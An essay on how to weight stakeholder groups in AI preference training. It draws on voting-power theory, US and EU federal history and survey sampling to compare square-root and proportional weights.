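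Some decisions are also worth more together than separately. An anonymous referee pointed out that military sanctions may work only if a council renews them several times, so a supporter who wins one vote in three may gain nothing. Koriyama and colleagues reply that linked decisions can count as one "theme", with diminishing returns across themes such as economics and religion. This reply works when the same people are on the same side throughout a theme, but it is less convincing when decisions are only partly linked. It is also unclear why winning on economic questions should make someone care less about religious ones.

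The curve can instead express a planner's dislike of inequality, and then it needs no psychological evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *Welfare, Voting and the Constitution of a Federal Assembly*, used simulated votes to compare rules that fall between equal and proportional representation. They found that degressive rules can be justified as a compromise between total welfare and the welfare of the worst-off. But the planner then has to choose how much inequality matters, and a developer whose power-mean objective already favours the worst-off would count the same concern twice by also using the curve.

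### Unequal stakes, dissent and allies

*Why not proportional?* (Laslier 2012) reviews the arguments for both proportional and degressive representation. The argument Laslier calls "pure majoritarian" treats every success as equally valuable and weights groups by what they have at stake. If the stakes per person are the same everywhere, the weights are proportional to population. If each person in a group of 2 million cares twice as much about a question as each person in a group of 3 million, the smaller group should win it, even without diminishing returns.

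Koriyama and colleagues agree that weights should follow stakes where these are known, but argue that people drafting a constitution cannot know them in advance. This is a fair defence of fixed weights for a constitution, but a weaker one where somebody can find out what each group cares about, because fixed extra weight helps a small group as much on questions that hardly matter to it as on questions that matter a lot.

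Disagreement within groups weakens the case further. Suppose in the two-group example each person has only a 60% chance of sharing their group's leaning. If the larger group wins every disagreement, its members get their way 60% of the time and the smaller group's members 50%. With logarithmic utility, this gap is too small to justify any concession to the smaller group. When a small group does get extra weight, its dissenters lose more often.

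The most serious difficulty is that groups have allies. Koriyama and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between countries can invalidate their result. If D always agreed with A, its million members would win as often as A's and would need no extra weight per head. A large group that usually stood alone might deserve more weight per head than a small one with many allies. Size matters in the formula only because members of small groups lose more often when groups lean independently. Someone who could observe how often each group lost could use that instead of size.

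But weighting people by how often they lose penalises those who are easy to please. In an example from *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), six voters elect a committee of 12. Three of them like many of the same candidates, and the other three have nothing in common with anyone. The rule with values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 gives every voter three members they approve of, but the first three voters get the same three, so half the electorate chooses only a quarter of the committee. A rule that gives each voter equal purchasing power lets those three voters choose half the committee, so they get four approved members each and the others get two each.

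## Whether a group sends one verdict or an average, and how alike its members are

Diminishing returns can justify giving smaller groups more weight per head, whether a group casts one vote or several. Penrose's argument for square-root weights also requires that each group cast its whole weight for whatever its majority prefers (bloc voting) and that members of a group form their opinions independently of one another. If either condition fails, the weights that satisfy the most people are proportional to group size.

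A developer chooses whether to summarise each group's preferences as one verdict or an average, but how alike the members are depends on the people in the group.

### Four cases

*Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations* (Kikuchi, 2022) covers both conditions with one model. Groups of different sizes choose between two options. Each group either votes as a bloc or passes on its members' average. If it passes on the average, a 60–40 split puts 60% of its weight on one option and 40% on the other. The option with more total weight wins, and welfare is the number of people who wanted that option minus the number who did not.

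In the model, groups are large and form their opinions independently of one another, and neither option is favored in advance. In one version, each member's opinion is a fair coin toss, so large groups split almost evenly. In the other, members' opinions are correlated, and a large group is as likely as a small one to split 70–30. The table shows how the best weight grows with the number of members, n.

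| | Group votes as a bloc | Group passes on its average |
|---|---|---|
| Members decide independently | √n | n |
| Members' opinions are correlated | n | n |

The right-hand column follows from arithmetic. A group's average vote multiplied by its number of members is the sum of its members' votes, so proportional weights give the same result as a direct vote of everybody. This holds for any number of groups and however people form their opinions. Proportional weights also give everyone equal influence, since each person in a group of n members moves its average by 1/n and the group's weight is proportional to n.

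With bloc voting, the best weight for a group depends on how many more people are on its winning side than on its losing side. If groups typically split 60–40, this margin is 200,000 people in a group of one million and 12.8 million in a group of 64 million, a ratio of 1 to 64. If members instead vote by coin toss, the ratio is only 1 to 8. Kikuchi proves both results for a large number of groups. With only a few groups, they can fail because a group's voting power may not match its weight.

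Kikuchi's formulas also measure the harm done by other weights. When members are correlated, welfare depends on the cosine of the angle between the list of weights a and the list of group sizes s:

Σ sᵢaᵢ / √(Σ sᵢ² × Σ aᵢ²).

This index equals 1 for proportional weights. For the five groups of 64, 25, 9, 1 and 1 million, it is 0.96 for square-root weights and 0.65 for equal weights. If the groups pass on averages and their margins follow a bell curve, the chance that the decision goes against the majority of people is the index's arccosine divided by π. That would happen on about 9% of questions with square-root weights and 28% with equal weights. If members decide independently, a different index applies, and the figures rise to 20% and 39%. With proportional weights, the decision never goes against the majority in either case.

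### The surplus of people behind a vote

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, give a more general rule for councils in which each country casts one vote. The rule sets a country's weight equal to the expected surplus of supporters over opponents among its people, given how its representative voted. If 62% of a country favours a proposal and 38% opposes it, the surplus is 24% of the population.

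The rule still applies if representatives rely on a poll or their own judgement instead of following their majority, though their votes would then carry less information about the people they represent. The rule can also count how strongly people feel, and it can weight a country's yes vote differently from its no vote if the two reveal different amounts of support. It does require opinions in different countries to be independent.

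Their example has three countries with one, one and three inhabitants, who all decide independently. Each person gains 1 if the decision goes their way and loses 1 if it does not. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the largest country decides everything, and the expected total for the five people is 1.5. The majority in that country outnumbers the minority by only 1.5 people on average, because the three usually split two to one. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 let any two countries outvote the third and raise the expected total to 1.75.

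If the largest country could divide its three votes according to its inhabitants' wishes, the total would be 1.875, the same as in a direct vote. The better weights therefore recover two-thirds of what bloc voting with proportional weights loses. They cannot recover the rest, because a bloc vote does not show whether the country split two to one or agreed unanimously. The problem persists in large unions, since by Kikuchi's formulas a council of many groups with independent members would overrule the popular majority on about 21% of questions even with the best bloc weights.

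### How little agreement it takes

Each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' votes. It is 0 if the members decide independently and 1 if they always agree. If yes and no are equally likely, two members agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2.

The group's margin is the sum of its members' votes. Each vote has a variance of 1, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of members adds ρ, so the variance of the margin is n + n(n − 1)ρ. The typical margin is the square root of this:

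√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

The margin grows as √n when (n − 1)ρ is much smaller than 1, and is close to n√ρ, and so proportional to n, when (n − 1)ρ is much larger than 1. The change happens at about 1/ρ members. The table shows the typical margin for a correlation of 0.01, which means that two members agree on 50.5% of questions instead of 50%.

| Members | Margin if independent | Margin if ρ = 0.01 |
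|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If the votes of any two members have a barely noticeable correlation of 0.01, the square root of group size is a good approximation of how the typical margin grows only for groups well below 100 members. In a group of one million, that correlation makes the typical margin 100 times larger than it would be if members voted independently, so the typical result is about 55–45 instead of an almost exact tie.

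For groups A and D, a correlation of 0.01 raises the ratio between the weights from 8 to 64. A correlation of one in a million raises it from 8 to about 46, and one in a hundred million raises it to about 10.

These figures assume that the correlation is the same in groups of every size. Barberà and Jackson show why that matters with a "block model", in which people in the same block always agree and people in different blocks decide independently. If the blocks are households of four, a larger country has more of them, so the chance that two random citizens share a household is inversely proportional to population, and the margin still grows as √n. If every country instead has ten equal blocks, such as regions or social classes, the correlation is about 0.1 everywhere and the margin is proportional to n.

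Barberà and Jackson find that the less-than-proportional voting weights in the EU's Nice Treaty fit one extreme of this model, and the proportional weights in the proposed Constitution fit the other. The choice between them then depends on whether people in large countries agree with one another less than people in small countries do, which is an empirical question.

### What election results show

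In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the square-root law on real elections. If voters decided independently, the winner's percentage margin would be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so a state with 100 times as many voters would have margins one-tenth as large. They fitted the curve c × n^γ to the margins in every US state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. γ would be −0.5 under the square-root law and 0 if margins were unrelated to the number of voters. The best fit was −0.16.

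They repeated the test for both chambers of US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe, excluding contests where the loser got less than 10% of the vote. The exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5 every time. Across all elections, margins shrank roughly as n^−0.1.

Gelman and colleagues attribute this to swings in opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters the same way at once, so a large electorate does not behave like a collection of independent small ones. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have varied about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but its results were hardly easier to predict.

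A simulation supports this explanation. It shifted each year's presidential results to tie the national vote, then randomly grouped the congressional districts into artificial states. This removed national, regional and state swings while keeping the districts intact. The exponent in the artificial states was −0.494, almost exactly what the square-root law predicts.

Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are basically fair and that square-root weights would give people in large groups too little weight. Their exponents still allow some extra weight per head for members of small groups. *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay* (Toth, 2022) summarises their range as margins that shrink at a rate between n^−0.1 and n^−0.2. The best weights for bloc voting would then grow at a rate between n^0.9 and n^0.8. A member of D would have between 1.5 and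 2.3 times the weight of a member of A, compared with 8 times under the square root.

Parties and candidates in these elections try to win over the middle, so votes on separate policies might produce different margins. But the relevant comparison is between large and small electorates, and the result was much the same in contests ranging from state legislative seats to national elections.

### Equal influence under shared opinion

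If members vote as if tossing coins, giving everyone an equal chance of casting the deciding vote also satisfies as many people as possible. The two goals diverge when members tend to agree. Grimmett considers a group whose members lean two to one in one direction or the other on every question. Each member's chance of breaking a tie then falls exponentially as the group grows. With 101 members, it is about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 13 if they tossed coins.

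To equalise voting power between groups of this kind, a council would have to give larger groups exponentially more power, which would be absurd. The surplus rule sets each group's weight at a third of its population. Grimmett suggests that, when votes are correlated, how often a person ends up on the winning side is more central than how often that person breaks a tie. If each of a group's n members has the same chance η of being on the winning side of its vote, the expected margin is n(2η − 1). This margin grows as √n only if η − ½ shrinks as 1/√n.

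### Two sources of agreement

Kirsch works out the best bloc weights for two ways people might come to agree. In the collective-bias model, a shared influence such as a church, a tradition or a common economic interest pushes everyone in a country in the same direction, with a strength that varies by question. Kirsch's example is a Catholic country whose voters may lean strongly one way on abortion but have no common view on speed limits.

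For each question, a bias Z between −1 and 1 sets the probability that each of a country's n members votes yes at (1 + Z)/2, and members then decide independently. The expected margin is close to n times the average absolute value of Z. If large and small countries are equally prone to bias, the best weights are proportional to population. If the typical bias shrinks as n^−a, the best weight grows as n^(1 − a) when a is less than ½, and as √n when a is greater. Any exponent between ½ and 1 is possible, so the model can reproduce the results of Gelman and colleagues. Toth extends this approach to several groups and shows that some can follow the square root while others do not.

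In Kirsch's second model, nobody pushes from outside, but people prefer to vote as the rest of their group does. Physicists use the same equations, called the mean-field or Curie–Weiss model, to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up. One number, β, measures how strongly members influence one another. Below a threshold of 1, the expected margin is about

√(2n / (π(1 − β))),

so the square root survives. Above the threshold, the margin is proportional to n. In a group of one million, the expected margin is about 2,500 people when β is 0.9 and about 500,000 when β is 1.1. The stronger influence tips the whole group to a result of roughly 75–25, in one direction or the other. At exactly 1, Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, find that the best weight grows as n^(3/4).

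The first of these results is consistent with the correlation formula. The square root still holds there, even though members influence one another, because each person's influence is spread over the whole group. When β is 0.9, the correlation between any two members is only about 9/n, so it falls as the group grows, as it does with households of fixed size.

Kirsch nevertheless favours the square root for constitutions, because they last for decades while patterns of agreement can change within a few years, and because churches, parties and unions are losing their hold on opinion in the West. Kirsch also thinks it more important to protect small countries from large ones than the reverse. The durability argument is much weaker for AI training, because a developer can measure agreement again before each new model. The argument for protecting small groups applies more readily, but it is a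 separate reason to give them extra weight and does not specifically support the square root.

### Estimating cohesion from votes

*Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate β for each group from its past votes and convert it into a bloc weight. It mentions recommendation engines and AI-based decision systems as possible uses. The method compares the average squared margin in a series of votes with the value the mean-field model predicts for each β. This calculation becomes exponentially harder as the population grows. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth, 2025) replaces it with an approximation that requires an amount of computation independent of population, but cannot give precise estimates close to the threshold.

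The estimates require each group's overall result on many questions, and members of different groups must not influence one another. A typical preference dataset, with a handful of annotators per question, does not provide this.

Of two groups of equal size, the more cohesive one gets more weight, which may seem unfair. It gets more because its bloc vote reflects a larger margin of supporters over opponents, while a divided group has nearly as many opponents as supporters. However, fixed weights give the cohesive group this advantage even on questions where it is split. Sending averages avoids this because each group's effect on a decision depends on how united it is on that question.

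### Choices along a scale

Many decisions set an amount rather than answer yes or no. *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems* (Maaser and Napel, 2006) studies choices along a line, such as the level of a tax. Each group's representative takes the position of its median member, who has equal numbers on either side. The council then adopts the weighted median of these positions. The aim is to give every person the same chance of being the median member of the group whose position wins.

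Within a group of n people, each has a 1/n chance of being the median member, so a group twice as large should determine the outcome twice as often. If people's positions are independent, large groups already have an advantage, because their medians vary less than those of small groups and usually lie nearer the centre, where the council's decision tends to fall. Proportional weights may therefore not be needed.

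Maaser and Napel found the best exponent by simulating 10 million decisions for each set of weights. With at least 15 groups, and sizes spread evenly between 0.5 and 99.5 million, the best exponent was almost exactly 0.5, the square root. With ten groups, it ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the sizes drawn. When most groups were similar in size, or a few were far larger than the rest, it sometimes took as many as 100 groups for the square root to be best.

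Square-root weights can therefore be fair even without yes-or-no votes, but only if each group sends a single position and its members' opinions are independent. If opinions within groups move together, the medians of large groups are no longer more central than those of small groups, and the fair weights move back towards proportionality, as Kurz and colleagues found.

A developer might face a choice like this when deciding how cautious an assistant should be. Taking the weighted median of the groups' medians would resemble this model. A weighted average of the groups' average positions would work differently, and with weights proportional to group size it would equal the average position of everyone in the groups.

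### Labels and averages in training

A developer training a reward model can use either an average or a single verdict from each group. The group sends an average if the developer records what fraction of its members prefer each answer, or averages the rewards they assign. It votes as a bloc if the developer reduces its members' judgements to one majority label per question and trains on those labels.

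Suppose 52% of group A prefers the first of two answers, while 80% of every other group prefers the second. The table shows the weighted support for the first answer.

| Summary used in training | Proportional weights | Square-root weights |
|---|---|---|
| One majority label per group | 64% | 44.4% |
| Share of members | 40.5% | 34.2% |

Across all 100 million people, 40.5% prefer the first answer. It still wins if each group sends only its majority label and the weights are proportional to population, because A's label counts 31 million dissenters as supporters. Square-root weights correct this mistake, but recording each group's shares avoids it. When the developer already has the shares, square-root weights understate support for the first answer.

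The later optimisation step magnifies small leads in reward, but it is not bloc voting in this sense because it happens after the groups' preferences have been combined. It is like a council adopting whichever option has more votes. Square-root weights partly make up for information lost earlier, when a group's split becomes a single label.

Even with majority labels, the square root of a group's population is rarely the right weight, because the label usually comes from a small panel of annotators. Suppose each group is represented by five annotators and all its members decide independently. The panel's label then gives no information about anyone outside the panel. Under Barberà and Jackson's rule, the label corresponds to an expected surplus of 1.875 people, whether the group has one million members or 64 million. All five groups should then have equal weight. If the panels differed in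 size, the weights would grow with the square root of panel size.

If members share opinions, the panel's verdict is evidence about the rest of the group. Suppose a group's level of support is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A majority among five random members then implies an expected surplus of 3/7 of the group, or about 27 million people in A and 430,000 in D. If the panels are the same size, the weights are again proportional to population.

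### Measuring agreement among annotators

A developer can estimate the correlation within a group by showing the same pair of answers to two of its members, in random order, and recording how often they agree. An agreement rate of g implies a correlation of 2g − 1, so 60% agreement means a correlation of 0.2.

For the square root to suit a group of 64 million, two members would have to agree on less than about 50.000001% of questions. No realistic study could confirm this, since even distinguishing 50.5% agreement from 50% takes about 40,000 independent pairs of judgements. A reward model would also learn almost nothing from annotators who agreed so little, because their choices would be close to random. A developer who trains on a group's preferences already assumes that its members share some of them.

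Members of a group may agree because some answers are better by almost anyone's standards, so high agreement within groups does not by itself show that the groups differ. Kirsch and Langner consider a union in which one common bias affects everybody. If the groups are large, nearly all their majorities fall on the same side, and it hardly matters how the weights are distributed.

Comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them is therefore useful. Suppose two members of the same group agree on 70% of questions and members of different groups on 65%. The correlations are 0.4 and 0.3, and group membership explains the difference of 0.1. That difference is small compared with the opinion everyone shares, but it makes a group's margin grow almost in proportion to its size once the group has more than a few dozen members. If the two rates were equal, knowing someone's group would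 not help predict their choices, and changing the group weights would have little effect on the answers the system learned to give.

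## Whether stakeholder groups are like states

A developer can measure whether belonging to a group predicts what people prefer, but agreement among a group's members doesn't entitle it to extra weight per person. Small states got their extra weight mostly by bargaining. Merlin (2013), in *Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union*, describes the American and European schemes as deals between small and big states, made with barely any reference to normative criteria. States had features that made such deals possible and partly justified them, but most stakeholder groups lack those features.

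### Refusing to join, and leaving

In 1787 the small states could have stayed out of the new union, so the large ones had to offer them something. Andreas Føllesdal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), calls such unions "coming together" federations. In these, independent states pool some powers and usually design the central government so that a majority cannot simply override a member. In a confederation, a looser union, members can typically also leave, as the United Kingdom left the EU.

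American states cannot leave, so the argument can apply to them only at the time they joined, and for most states it doesn't apply even then. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) that almost three-quarters of the present states had never been independent. Congress made most of these from territory the union already held, and still gave each one two senators.

The speakers of a language cannot collectively refuse to let a developer train on their preferences. Individual annotators can turn down the work, and users can switch to another product, but the developer can usually replace them. A few groups do control something the developer needs. A small nation might control most of the recordings of its language, and a national government can keep a product off its market. But such a group's bargaining power depends on what it controls rather than its size, so it gives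 no basis for choosing an exponent to weight groups by size.

Føllesdal also describes "holding together" federations, such as India, Belgium and Spain, in which an existing state gives powers to territorial minorities that might otherwise break away. These minorities often control particular matters, such as language, while the majority keeps broad powers over the rest. A developer could similarly let speakers of a small language decide how the system writes that language, without changing their weight on other questions.

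### A government that can speak for its people

A minister in the EU Council can take a position, trade concessions and answer for them at home. In AI training, a stakeholder group's position is whatever the developer computes from the answers of some people who share a label. Those people may never have met, nobody chose them to represent the rest of the group, and they cannot accept a compromise on anyone else's behalf.

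Some groups have organisations, but a patients' association, for example, represents its members, who may differ a good deal from patients in general. Indigenous peoples with elected institutions are more like states. The Sámi elect parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and a developer could negotiate with these parliaments instead of using a handful of annotators to guess what the Sámi want.

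Unlike most stakeholder groups, governments also have public duties, which can justify giving them a voice apart from their residents' preferences. In *Reynolds* the Court let state legislatures take some account of counties and cities when drawing districts, as long as the districts stayed substantially equal in population. It reasoned that local governments carry out part of the state's business and that many state laws concern a single locality.

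### One state for each citizen

Each resident of a union is counted in one state, so the state populations add up to the population of the union, but stakeholder groups overlap. A Welsh-speaking nurse with diabetes belongs to at least three. If a developer gives a group of n members weight n^α and divides it equally among them, the nurse's weight is the sum of n^(α − 1) over all the nurse's groups. Even when α is 1, which is meant to weight everyone equally, the nurse counts at least three times as much as a person in only one group.

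The developer could make the groups mutually exclusive by treating every combination of characteristics as a separate group. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any members. A strictly degressive rule would give the rarest combinations the most weight per member.

Another option is to let people choose their own group. Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, two Austrian socialists whom Føllesdal discusses, explored federations whose members would be scattered cultural communities instead of territories. In Renner's scheme, each citizen would declare a nationality. That works for one characteristic that people hold for life, but less well for the nurse, who may care about Welsh on one question and about diabetes on the next.

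### Borders that already exist

Delaware's borders already existed when the delegates of 1787 gave each state two senators. This kind of fact was important to the Supreme Court when it considered a proposal by Alabama's legislature for a state senate with one member for each of the 67 counties. The Court rejected the comparison with the US Senate on the grounds that the original states had been independent parties to a bargain, whereas a state creates its own counties and decides their number and powers.

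A group that exists only as a category in a developer's dataset is like the Alabama county. Deaf people and Basque speakers existed before any developer counted them, so they have a stronger claim to be treated like states. But the developer still decides whether to list them, and whether as one group or several.

### Groups with a claim of their own

Some groups might deserve extra weight for reasons unrelated to statehood. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) separates protections for individuals, for ethnic, linguistic or religious minorities, and for people in rural territories, and argues that some minority protections are more essential to liberal democracy than others. Under that argument, a linguistic minority could have a stronger claim to extra weight than Wyoming does.

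The strongest argument concerns persistent minorities, which lose nearly every vote because the same majority is always against them. Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that majority rule can then conflict with political equality, one of the values that should justify it. Everyone has one vote, but members of the majority also gain power from their numbers, because many others want the same things. Abizadeh concludes that democratic equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, including federalism.

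Da Silva (2024), in *A(nother) Democratic Case for Federalism*, starts by asking who should take part in a decision. If it should be the people the decision affects, or the people who must obey it, then different decisions belong to different publics, and one country may need several peoples with final authority over different subjects. Such arrangements can leave some people better off than others. Føllesdal (2001), in *Federal Inequality Among Equals*, accepts some inequality of income and wealth as a result of letting people control their own sub-unit, as long as the inequality brings no misery, domination or unfair procedures.

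These are good arguments for giving some groups special treatment, but they don't support weights that depend on size. Suppose the million members of group D always disagree with the other 99 million people. Square-root weights raise D's share from 1% to 5.6%, and D still loses every time. The extra weight can change a result only when the other groups are closely divided, and a persistent minority keeps losing because the others are not. Size is also a poor guide to which groups lack allies, as it was in the argument from diminishing returns.

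Abizadeh and Da Silva defend federalism, under which a minority can decide some matters for itself. Gerken, in *A New Progressive Federalism*, likewise points out that minorities and dissenters can rule at the local level instead of depending only on national protection of their rights. A developer could similarly give a group control over the answers that mainly concern its members.

### The case that only individuals count

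Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for the Court in *Reynolds* that legislators "represent people, not trees or acres." He imagined a law that multiplied the votes of people in one part of a state by two, five or ten. He argued that no court could uphold such a law, and that giving unequal populations the same number of legislators has an identical effect. In Alabama's senate at the time, Lowndes County had one seat for 15,417 people, while two larger counties shared one seat for 98,135, a ratio of about 6 to 1. The ratio between members of D and A under square-root weights is larger, at 8 to 1.

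Warren thought the constitution could protect minorities without letting them control a legislature. In training, the counterpart of a constitutional right would be a rule that no amount of preference data can override, such as one against answers that demean a religion.

In a companion case from Colorado, the U.S. Supreme Court also held that a majority cannot give away an individual's equal vote, so voters' power to change a scheme by referendum does not justify unequal weights. The Court held that history and geography do not justify them either. Legomsky (2025), in *Democracy*, goes further and counts equal Senate seats among the structural barriers to majority rule, which implies that even states have a bad claim to extra weight.

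Warren's argument depends on all voters having the same relation to the legislature. A developer can check whether this premise holds for people and an AI system, and it does not. A medical assistant's answers about insulin matter far more to people with diabetes than to most of the people who might rate them. But this supports weighting people by their stakes, not by the size of their group.

The individualist view is harder to defend when people value something they can only have together. Nobody can keep a language alive alone, and if an AI system writes it badly for long enough, its speakers may lose more than we would estimate by counting dissatisfied users. This could justify guaranteeing them a minimum standard of service, but it is no reason to favour a group of 9 million over one of 25 million when neither language is in danger.

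### How splitting a group adds weight

With proportional weights and averaged preferences, it makes no difference where the boundaries between groups lie. Degressive weights make boundaries valuable. If a group of n people has weight n^α, dividing it into k equal parts gives the parts a total weight of

k × (n/k)^α = k^(1 − α) × n^α.

The total therefore rises by a factor of k^(1 − α). This factor is 1 under proportional weighting, √k under square-root weighting and k under equal weighting. The table shows what happens if a developer divides group A's 64 million members into four groups of 16 million.

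| Rule | A whole | A in four parts | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 64% | 64% | 1% | 1% |
| Square root | 44.4% | 61.5% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 42% | 57% | 10.5% | 6.75% |
| Equal | 20% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |

Under the square root, A originally has 8 of the 18 units of weight. Each of its four parts has 4 units, so together they have 16 of 26. If the developer divides A into five parts, A's members have almost exactly their proportional share of 64%. With more parts they have more than that, so a rule meant to help small groups favours the largest one. Merging groups reduces their share. If the developer combines D and E into one group of two million, their joint share falls from 11.1% to 8.1%.

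This can happen without anyone cheating. A developer probably knows most about the populations that supply most of its annotators, and could easily list American, British and Australian English speakers separately while treating all Arabic speakers as one group.

A state may also have reasons to stay whole that a category in a dataset lacks. The terms on which Texas joined the United States in 1845 allowed it to be divided into up to five states, which would have had ten senators. A few years later, Senator Daniel Webster drew up a plan to divide it into three. According to *Congress and the Territorial Expansion of the United States* (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, 1999), Texans objected because they worried about the effects on trade, and many did not want a neighbour that might abolish slavery.

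### Two Dakotas, four senators

The Senate gives every state the same weight, so admitting a territory as two states instead of one doubles its senators. In 1888 the Democratic majority in the House killed a bill to divide Dakota Territory, where most voters were Republicans, suspecting that Senate Republicans wanted four new senators instead of two (Prairie Public, 2022). North Dakota Studies' *Early Settlement of North Dakota* confirms that the Republican Party pressed for division because it wanted more power in the Senate.

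But many Dakotans wanted division too. Snopes' *Was Dakota Territory Split Into 2 States To Get More Republican Senators?* quotes the historian Elwyn Robinson, who wrote that leaders in the south had planned the split from the beginning. The railways ran east and west, so the two halves had little contact. In 1883 northerners moved the capital from Yankton to Bismarck, which made relations worse, and southerners drafted their own constitution. By 1890 the south had 348,600 people and the north 190,983, both more than most earlier states had when they joined.

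After Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in November 1888, the outgoing Democratic House settled for a bill that admitted Washington and Montana along with the two Dakotas. Democrats thought they could win Montana, and North Dakota Studies describes them as hoping to win some friends in the new states. Congress's *Enabling Act*, approved on 22 February 1889, lists the division of Dakota first among its purposes. Both Dakotas became states that November.

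The Republicans gained less from their western states than they had hoped. McCarty and colleagues find that western Republicans generally supported the party on tariffs but often deserted it on currency. The extra Senate seats remain, though both disputes are long over. At the 2020 census, the two Dakotas together had about 1.67 million people, fewer than Idaho, but twice as many senators.

The two halves of Dakota had real differences, but the party that divided them also expected to benefit. A developer who splits a large stakeholder group may have equally mixed reasons, so examining the developer's motives will not settle whether the split is fair.

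### Who has to consent

Under the US Constitution (*Article 4, Section 3, Clause 1*, in The Founders' Constitution), Congress may admit new states, but it cannot form one inside an existing state, or join states together, unless the state legislatures concerned agree. Madison explained in *Federalist, no. 43* that the ban on forced partition would reassure the larger states and the ban on forced mergers would reassure the smaller ones. The rule did not apply to Dakota because it was still a territory.

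The rule protects a state that does not want to be divided. It gives less protection to the other states, whose weight shrinks when a new one enters. Their only protection is their votes in Congress, and McCarty and colleagues find that these votes followed whatever conflict divided politicians at the time. In 1845, for example, the House split almost purely by region when it rejected a provision that could have turned Florida into two slave states.

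Congress has also relaxed its own standards for admitting states. It admitted West Virginia in 1863 with the consent of a pro-Union legislature that governed only part of Virginia. By custom, a new state needed enough people to fill one House seat, which after the 1860 census meant 127,381. Nevada, which became a state in 1864, had 6,857 people in that census. *Stacking the Senate, Changing the Nation* (Stewart and Weingast, 1992) quotes Senator Benjamin Wade's prediction in 1863 that Nevada would have more than 150,000 people within a year, a number it reached in 1950.

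The EU has a stronger safeguard, because every member must agree to admit a new one and must ratify its accession treaty. A country that split in two could not gain a second seat in the Council unless all the others accepted the loss of influence. However, this also lets any one government block a change, which is why Parliament's seats are still decided by bargaining.

### Fixing the list before the weights

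In training, the developer defines the groups, sets their weights and usually answers to none of them. The nearest equivalent to a consent rule would be a published procedure for choosing the groups, with the list fixed before anyone chooses the weights. The procedure should state what evidence is needed to show that a group's members differ from other people, how small a group can be, and how to count someone who belongs to several. It should also let people ask for a group to be added, divided or merged, preferably by applying to someone outside the developer.

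The order matters because anyone who knows that the weights will be square roots can work out which split would help. After the first round of training, though, everyone will have a fair idea of which rule the developer prefers. Another safeguard would be to have the parts of a divided group share its original weight until the next full review. Dividing A into four would then give each part 11.1% and leave D at 5.6%. However, a distinct community counted as part of a large group might have to wait for the weight it deserves.

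Nevada's case suggests that a minimum size should be based on measured numbers rather than forecasts. Publishing the list will at least let people find out if they are missing from it, though it will not make the list fair.

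## Setting group weights in a training objective

After choosing the groups, a developer must decide where in training the weights apply. They can affect how many people the developer recruits from each group, how much each group's comparisons count in fitting the reward model, and how much each group's reward counts in choosing between systems. A union makes a single decision about influence when it allots votes, whereas a developer can set the number of people asked separately from their influence. The square root suits the number of people asked better than their influence.

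### Recruiting, fitting and combining

Suppose group g supplies m_g comparisons, and L_g is the reward model's average error (its loss) on them. Pooled training minimises the sum of m_g × L_g, which is why recruitment sets each group's weight. The developer can break this link by minimising

Σ v_g × L_g

instead, where v_g is the weight the group is meant to have. Each comparison then counts v_g/m_g. Doubling a group's comparisons now tells the developer more about that group without making it more important.

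The developer could also fit a separate reward model for each group and look for the system that maximises

Σ w_g × R_g,

where R_g is the mean reward that group g's model gives to the system's answers. The groups then no longer compete in the fit, and their relative influence depends on w_g.

These two methods can favour different answers even if v_g and w_g are the same. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights for labelling from the weights for welfare. In the paper's simplified model, pooled training affects people's welfare as if the system answered each question by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, their comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer it. A large group with a slight preference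 can then outweigh a small group with a lot at stake. A sum of rewards would account for the strength of each group's preference, provided the rewards measure it on a common scale.

### How many people to ask

Survey statisticians often need accurate figures for small groups but don't want to give those groups extra influence. Gonzalez (2012), in *Rescaling sampling weights and selecting mini-samples from large-scale assessment databases*, imagines a city with 1,000, 500 and 300 students in three school tracks. A researcher who tests 60 students from each track learns about all three equally well. To describe the whole city, the researcher counts each tested student as 16.67, 8.33 or 5 students, depending on the track, which restores the original proportions.

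Power allocation, a rule for choosing such samples that the statistician Michael Bankier proposed in 1988, has the same form as the size-exponent family. It gives a group of N people a share of the sample proportional to N^p (Molefe and Clark, 2015, *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*).

Bankier suggested choosing p according to which estimates matter most, and a short calculation shows when this gives the square root. The squared error of a group's estimate is roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of people asked. If accuracy for a group of size N matters in proportion to N^q, the best design minimises the sum of N^q/m across groups for a fixed total sample. Moving one person from one group's sample to another's stops helping when N^q/m² is the same for every group, so m should be proportional to N^(q/2). If accuracy matters in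 proportion to group size, q is 1 and each group's sample should be proportional to the square root of its size.

This argument doesn't rely on any of Penrose's assumptions about voting, but it does assume that opinions vary equally within each group. Molefe and Clark call q = 1 a sensible compromise in many cases and note that it has motivated the design of household samples in Vietnam and South Africa.

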